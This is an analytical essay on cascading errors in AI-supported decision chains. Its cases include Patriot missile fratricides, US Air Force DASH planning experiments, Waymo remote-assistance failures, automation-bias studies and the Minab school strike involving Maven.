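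A friendly aircraft should answer an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider air picture.

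The crew had about one minute to decide. They saw a missile symbol heading straight towards them, challenged the track and got no reply. But the missing reply was one of the criteria for classifying a track as hostile, so it did not independently confirm the label. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

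DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed that failure as only one of eight contributory factors, along with the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's isolation. The British list explains more, because the transponder fault would not have led to a launch without a classification rule that a descending aircraft could meet.

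After this incident, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed in early April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher that became ready would fire at once. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

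*Machine Failing* explains how the false track could arise. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, known as ghost tracks. The radars' interaction created an object that neither would have reported alone, whereas a shared blind spot might only have kept them from correcting each other's errors.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military inquiry traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

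The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system. The Board found that the links between air-defence systems, and their ability to match tracks from different sensors, were much weaker than people assumed, and that a battery could be "very much alone". Better links would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, but they would also have created more chances to count the same report twice.

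Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate per flight could lead to an unacceptable share of mistaken engagements. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days that the Board examined, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about four in five alarms would have been false. The two actual shootdowns correspond to about one flight in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

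### Could anyone have foreseen these failures?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Better design can make them rarer, but engineers can't predict every interaction.

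*Machine Failing* accepts that the theory fits the ghost track reasonably well, but argues that the Tornado case was more preventable. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) strongly supports this. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but software upgrades did not fully address the problem and operator training did not cover it. IFF's poor performance was also known from exercises. The Tornado crew died partly because of faults that earlier tests had found, so more testing would not have saved them unless someone had acted on the results.

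The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control because Patriot crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In both cases, the decision depended on information that was already wrong when it reached a person, however much such trust weakens human checks.

### The DASH experiments

Recent recommenders are much faster than human planners, and the US Air Force has tested them in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In DASH-2, in summer 2025, seven developer teams had two weeks to build tools that matched available aircraft and weapons to targets that others had already identified. Crews then worked on these matching problems with and without the tools.

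The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the AI tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The article describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reports that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

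Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, gave a more cautious account a few days later. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore produced options about 400 times as fast, but he warned that some of them would not work. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (2025), was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather.

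The two accounts can both be true. The Department of War gives no validity rate for the human teams, so equal accuracy could mean that the teams and the software both made many mistakes. The number of options also matters, because if 30% of 6,000 were invalid, people would have to recognise 1,800 bad ones. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch. In the infrared example, the software apparently left out a relevant fact instead of inventing a false one, so this is probably not a hallucination in the usual sense, despite The War Zone's headline.

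DASH-3, held that autumn with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, required longer plans. The problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

| | Best DASH-3 tool | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
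| Viable and tactically valid options | 97% | 48% |

The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Many participants were working outside their training, with unfamiliar data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the 97% tool had standardised the briefing's data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form the software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating options was also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

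The published accounts do not describe anyone corrupting the inputs, for example with ghosts, swapped identities or repeated reports from one source. Organisers of DASH-3 did add weather effects by hand, such as closing an airfield, but this changed the situation without giving the tools false information about it. Henley reports that the team saw no hallucinations, but those are errors that the tools themselves introduce. The results are therefore useful evidence about speed and about planning from clean data, but provide little evidence about how errors spread.

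Validity scores could hide such errors, because judges who check a plan only against the briefing will approve sending a patrol boat to vessel C. To test error propagation, evaluators could insert a ghost into some of the problems, compare the tool's plans with the true situation, and record whether the tool or its user detected the ghost.

In operational use, some of the input would come from image-recognition models. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the US military's recognition and targeting software, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. These figures are for software from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be much better. But even if a model labelled 95% of objects correctly, a list of 20 would contain one wrong label on average, and a recommender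 could produce a valid plan for the wrong object.

### Tracing a bad recommendation before deployment

Larwood and colleagues propose a method that designers can use to look for some of these failures before they have a working system to test. They illustrate it with a fictional AI assistant for air traffic controllers, inspired by a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy controller missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

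The analysts first diagram the person's and the software's cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting side by side, and mark every point where information passes between the two. At each point, they ask how accurate the software's output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same output. They also ask how much a small change in the input alters the output, how the software handles uncertainty, and how it behaves near its design limits. Finally, they trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

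In the example, the assistant recommends a new landing order that the controller can't understand in time. Larwood and colleagues trace this back to two possible causes, either unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing after small changes in the input. Tracing forwards, they find that the controller may start ignoring the assistant altogether or may accept its recommendations without understanding them.

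Small changes in probability could make the recommender keep redirecting the same patrol boat. If vessel C's probability moves between 0.49 and 0.51 as new radar data arrive, its score moves back and forth across B's 4.0. One remedy is hysteresis, a rule that changes the recommendation only when the new option is better by a set margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, C's probability would have to rise to about 0.57 before the boat left B. Larwood and colleagues note that a step with hysteresis can dampen instability from the step before it, but several unstable steps in a row may amplify it. The drawback is that hysteresis slows the response when C really is a yacht heading for the rocks.

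The method lists possible failures but does not estimate how often each would happen. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures through a system, and their example focuses on the exchange between the assistant and the controller. In the patrol-boat case, an analysis limited to that exchange could easily miss that the same radar data reached the coastguard three times, because the double counting happened before the recommender received its first track.

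## What a human reviewer catches and misses

If a recommender ranks vessel C first and C does not exist, the coastguard's duty officer is the last person who can stop the mistake before a crew leaves port. She needs independent information, such as a radio call or a view from a coastal camera, because rechecking the same track won't show her that it is false. She also needs enough time to get that information, the authority to refuse the recommendation or wait, and the habit of refusing when the evidence calls for it, which she may lose if the software has been right for months. If she lacks any one of these, her approval provides little protection.

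The pilots who met the altimeter fault on earlier landings of the Turkish Airlines Boeing disconnected the autothrottle. They could see their speed and thrust on other instruments, had time to act, and were free to disconnect it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east along a street in Austin, Texas. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus.

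The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and one more car followed. There was no crash.

The duty officer's job is to stop a bad recommendation, but in Austin the car had already stopped, so the agent could only keep it there or let it go. This kind of review can end a needless wait, but it can also turn a safe decision into a dangerous one.

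The NTSB's preliminary account gives neither a probable cause nor a reason for the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility that the agent saw outdated images or lacked a US driving licence. Neither seems likely. The stop arms stayed out long enough for six vehicles to pass, whereas Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States, although a median doesn't rule out a bad connection that morning. The Waymo staff who need only a foreign licence work abroad, according to the senator's report.

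All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo says its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff. This safeguard is weakest when the car needs help. To reject the "No", the car would have needed fairly high confidence that the signals were active, and it had requested help because it lacked that confidence.

A car can still treat a remote agent's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car puts the probability that a bus's signals are active at 80%, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" multiplies the prior odds of 4 to 1 by 0.02 / 0.98, which lowers the probability to about 7.5%. If passing a bus that is loading children is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%, so it should stay where it is and ask another agent. A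 second "No" would lower the probability to about 0.2% if the two agents' errors were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes a similar case in Austin on 25 March. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that on 6 November the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school buses had worked. It is unclear how many of these cases involved remote staff. The January event shows how a reviewer's mistake can affect the way a car drives, but there are no public figures on how often this happens.

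### Too many questions at once

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff were late in answering the cars' requests for confirmation. According to a Waymo director's account in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars had few problems at first but overloaded the staff with requests as the evening went on. Waymo says it had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

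A system that copes well on ordinary days can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every 100 minutes on average, or 10 requests a minute in total. Staff can clear 20 a minute, so they seem to have plenty of spare capacity. Then a power cut triples the rate to 30 a minute. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after 15 minutes 150 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes. If the rate then falls back to 10 a minute, staff need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

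A few more staff would help only a little. With a tenth more capacity, or 22 requests a minute, 120 requests would still be waiting after 15 minutes, and a new one would wait about five and a half minutes. Cutting the number of requests by a third would stop the steady growth of the queue. Staff could also work faster. If ten people clear 20 requests a minute, each spends 30 seconds on a request. To keep up with 30 requests a minute, they would have to spend only 20 seconds on each. Cars would then wait less, but staff would check each request less carefully.

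*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car may account for several of the stoppages in Waymo's data. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and a robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

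City staff who tried to bypass the queue by phone also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. The hotline could not serve as an independent backup because the power cut overloaded both channels at the same time.

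In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. They respond only when a car sends a request, and don't watch the cars continuously. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* describes a San Francisco supervisor's disbelief that Waymo did not expect the number or location of these staff to cause problems in a future emergency.

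Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask remote staff fewer questions. It can now tell the cars about a regional power cut so that they can cross dark intersections without asking. This should shorten the queue far more than a few extra staff would, but it also removes a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often staff had prevented a mistake. If they had corrected one crossing in 1,000, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would let through seven errors, whereas if they had corrected none, the check would only have caused delay. Waymo has not published the correction rate, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

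### Correct data, wrong reading

The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They had correct data available but reached a wrong conclusion about the climbing airliner. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label from their system.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

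Only one of the two possible explanations in *Machine Failing* concerns how much crew members trusted the machine. The reassigned track number may have given them data about the wrong aircraft, in which case they trusted the machine too readily and should have checked which aircraft the data described. Alternatively, they may have misread the display, mistaking distance for altitude.

These explanations call for different remedies. Training people to trust the system more might have helped a crew that had rejected its output, but it would not have helped a crew that was reading data for the wrong aircraft. Rereading the altitude a few seconds later could have revealed a simple misreading, but only if the crew member used the correct track number.

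Having several reviewers doesn't solve this problem by itself. If crew members repeated one member's report of a descent, or used the same wrong track number, their agreement added no evidence. Similarly, the coastguard that received one radar echo through three organisations still had only one observation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and had all attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

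Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an adviser and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

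For the main analysis, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, estimated for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

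The estimates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public are the more useful measure, since people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. The difference is fairly clear, because the 95% intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

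The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in 44% of their rounds. That gives about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, 45% greatly overstates distrust. The figures for wrong advice would be somewhat too low, because a person whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to abandon.

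The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they thought the adviser was well tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of well-judged trust. It would be sensible if such descriptions were reliable, but in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

People in the experiment probably resisted wrong advice more than they would at work, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation. A duty officer usually sees the ranked list first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Tempe crash is closer to that kind of error, since the operator was looking at her phone and the car's software gave no warning.

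In other fields, evidence of automation bias varies with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Studies of online workers who earn more by finishing quickly may tell us little about an experienced officer, though an officer with a long queue may also have a reason to hurry.

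Accurate automation can make people check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, leaving errors in 2% of cases. If a better model errs in only 1% of cases and reviewers, now less alert, catch only 30% of its errors, that rate falls to 0.7%. Reviewers then prevent errors in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 8% before.

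### Approving targets at speed

Military targeting software has greatly shortened the time between an image and a decision. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Maven that found 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that US forces struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours with Maven's help.

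That is an average of one target about every three minutes, but each check could have taken longer. Twenty teams working in parallel could have spent almost an hour on each target, and staff may have reviewed many targets before the first strike.

Faster work also does not have to mean shorter checks. Stanley (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, argued that good image recognition was not enough while analysts had to switch between eight disconnected screens. If software gathers the same evidence on one screen in a minute instead of an hour, a reviewer can use the time saved to examine it. But if commanders use that time to approve more targets, the reviewer gets no extra time to examine the evidence.

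The best-known accounts of hurried approval concern Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest people as targets. Early reports claimed that reviewers had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, based on later reporting by the Washington Post. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence in an identification its commanders required under their rules of engagement.

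The rule for accepting suggestions, set before any individual review, may determine which errors get through. Suppose commanders accept suggestions with a 90% probability of being correct. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about one in ten suggestions at that level will be wrong. A reviewer who follows the rule will approve them however carefully she reads the record, unless she has other information and the authority to apply a stricter standard. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that procedures that tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants can cause errors even if no individual is prone to automation bias.

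The issue came up at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, months after a deadly strike on a school at Minab in Iran. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The queue example supports their concern, because if suggestions arrive faster than staff can check them, either the suggestions wait or the checks become shorter. But the figures on Maven measure only speed and the number of strikes. Judging the quality of review would also require knowing how many suggestions staff rejected, how many of those were wrong, and how many wrong ones they approved.

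### When people catch errors that machines miss

Defenders of human review argue that people catch machine errors, and good evidence shows that they can. The crews who disconnected the Boeing's autothrottle caught such errors. In figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers were also much better than Maven at identifying tanks. A soldier could have used that skill to correct many of Maven's mistakes, but only if she examined the image herself and didn't just see Maven's label.

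But reviewers also reject correct outputs. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. If she makes the right decision whenever she catches an error, review reduces the number of wrong decisions when

e × c > (1 − e) × r

Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer prevents 60 errors in every 1,000 cases and adds 45, a modest gain. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer prevents 6 errors and adds about 50.

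Reviewing accurate machines can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. In the second case, review is worthwhile if approving a wrong output is more than about eight times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A strike on the wrong building easily exceeds that threshold. A needless wait at a dark traffic signal may do little harm on an ordinary day, but during the power cut such waits added up and blocked ambulances and fire engines.

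Designers can also raise c. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective measures against automation bias make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. A coastguard could encourage independent judgment by asking the duty officer to assess the radar and camera data before the software shows its ranking. That takes longer, so it may work for a few high-risk decisions an hour but not for hundreds.

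A bill in the US Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for five years after the law took effect, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). How much this helps would depend on where the second source got its information, since a human analyst who relies on the same image as the software can repeat its mistake. The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be no time for such a check; the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, for example, had about a minute.

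## The strike on the school at Minab: was it a cascading AI failure?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US target records reportedly still listed it as a military site. US forces had prepared their targets with Maven, so many critics blamed AI, while others blamed the analysts who kept the records. The strike is hard to classify as a cascading AI failure because the first error seems to have been an outdated database entry rather than a model's mistake.

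Counts of the dead differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

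### What the US government has confirmed

As of 27 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its conclusions, according to ABC Color. Officials involved in the inquiry had said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold it back until after the November midterms at the earliest. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days can't begin while the inquiry is open.

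US responsibility for the strike is much better established than the reasons for it. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), linked the impact to a US attack. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

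A UN fact-finding mission went further on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had directed the strikes at the school building and that this was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site, so it considered the failure to update and check the intelligence worse than negligence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but this is the most formal public finding so far.

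Almost everything else about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials.

### From an old record to a recommended target

The Los Angeles Times has the most detailed account, which includes Bloomberg's interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The table lists the main steps in that account and the basis for each.

| When | Reported step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
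| By 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database | Bloomberg's reporting from June 2026 |
| Before the war | The site enters Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Before the war | The site becomes one of the recommended first-day targets | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
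| Before the war | Staff use Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Before the war | No civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |

The satellite images are the strongest evidence, because anyone can buy and check them. They show a single compound in 2013 and a fence with a separate school entrance in 2016, according to The New Arab. By 2018, the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

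Analysts choose possible targets years in advance. Once a site is in the database, they may not review it again until commanders consider a strike, a former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a tool without such a link.

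These weaknesses predated the strike. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the system.

Old photographs alone probably don't explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, entrances and playground were in place by then. If the figure is right, even the old images should have shown a school, and the problem was that nobody had revised the label.

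It is less clear how much software contributed to the recommendation. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound probably came from a list people had compiled over decades, and that Claude's role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. Both accounts could be partly true if the software ranked sites that people had already listed.

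The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not checked it adequately. If so, the old classification may not have been the only reason for the strike. False beliefs about who was there and what the building was could have reinforced each other, but the officials' published account centres on the outdated classification.

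### Too much trust in Maven, or too little attention to warnings

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. If staff skipped their own checks because they saw no alert, they made an omission error, which is a form of automation bias.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations even if the staff's misunderstanding contributed to the strike.

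Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who built the target list. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. Software for such comparisons existed, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

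His article appeared in March, months before the officials' account. It is mainly about who made the first error, while the officials' complaint about Maven is about why nobody corrected that error later, so both can be right. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database, which suggests that slower, older methods could also have failed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, partly supports each side. He warned in Albergotti's article against relying too much on machine outputs, but he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

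CNN's reporting makes the claim of excessive trust harder to assess because it differs from Bloomberg's account, in which people waited for a warning that didn't come. According to The New Arab, CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency". Common Dreams adds that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking.

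The two accounts could describe different people. Senior commanders might have dismissed a general warning while staff below them assumed that Maven would identify any individual faulty record. The target-development platform might also be separate from Maven. Without the Pentagon's report, it isn't possible to tell.

A general warning about old data would also have been hard to use. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 target records are old enough to trigger an alert, and that eight of those are wrong. Only one alert in 100 then points to a real error, and the alerts don't show which. Rechecking all 800 records might still be feasible, since 20 analysts could finish in 20 hours if each check took half an hour. That delay would be small compared with the harm from one wrong strike, but commanders who wanted to hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours may have thought it too long.

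### A cascade and its missing barriers

If the officials' account is right, the strike fits the definition of a cascading failure, because the stale record led to a false recommendation, which led to a wrong approval. Maven received a well-formed entry with false content, much as a car's planner does when perception misreads a traffic light. The error was also planning-critical, since according to Albergotti's military experts, the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

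The first error was in a record that was presumably correct when analysts made it and became false because the site changed. Most errors in self-driving cars arise differently. The stale track at the pedestrian crossing is similar, but the record stayed out of date for years instead of seconds.

The correction existed by 2019 but had no way to reach the people who needed it. Two systems that needed to exchange a message apparently had no interface, so tests of the existing connections could all have passed. This differs from the failure that Maier's warning about the dangers at interfaces usually brings to mind, which is a bad message between two connected systems.

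Some of the reported failures were not part of the cascade, because the old record didn't cause them. They include the cuts that shrank the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90% and Centcom's own team from ten people to one, and the order for a massive opening attack. These decisions removed or weakened barriers that might have stopped the error. A civilian-harm review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

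The strike also had elements of a common-cause failure. The demand for speed may have both shortened reviews and led commanders to bypass alerts, so two barriers could have failed for the same reason. If the repeated reviews of the building all started from the same database entry, their agreement would have added little evidence.

The case for calling the strike an AI failure is weaker. There is no public evidence that a model mistook the school for a military building. The software reportedly passed the error on, and it may have made the error harder to stop by speeding up the work and leading some staff to believe that it checked for old data. The strike is probably best described as a cascading failure that passed through an AI-supported system.

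Software can still increase the harm from bad records that people created by helping a force strike more targets. Suppose 1% of the records on a target list are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. A force that strikes 100 targets would hit an average of 0.5 wrong targets, and one that strikes 1,000 would hit five. Albergotti, who rejects the claim that AI caused the strike, warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale.

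### What a recognition test would have shown

A test of recognition accuracy would probably have missed the problem. A model that correctly labeled 95% of buildings in a static dataset of satellite images would have the same score whether or not anyone ever ran it on the site at Minab. Albergotti reports that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less often for fixed sites that analysts have already classified. A better model would not have helped if the chain took the label from the database instead of from a new image.

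If tested on a recent image of the school, the model might even have correctly identified it as civilian. A satellite analysis by the Associated Press, cited by Hürriyet Daily News, found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian. Testers might then have taken the model's correct answer as evidence that the targeting process was safe.

The test's labels could also be out of date. If the testers took them from the target database, they would mark "school" as an error and "military facility" as correct.

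Recognition accuracy would matter more if every strike required a new image and classification beforehand. Even then, the building would be spared only if the correct label overrode the old one or reached someone who could stop the strike.

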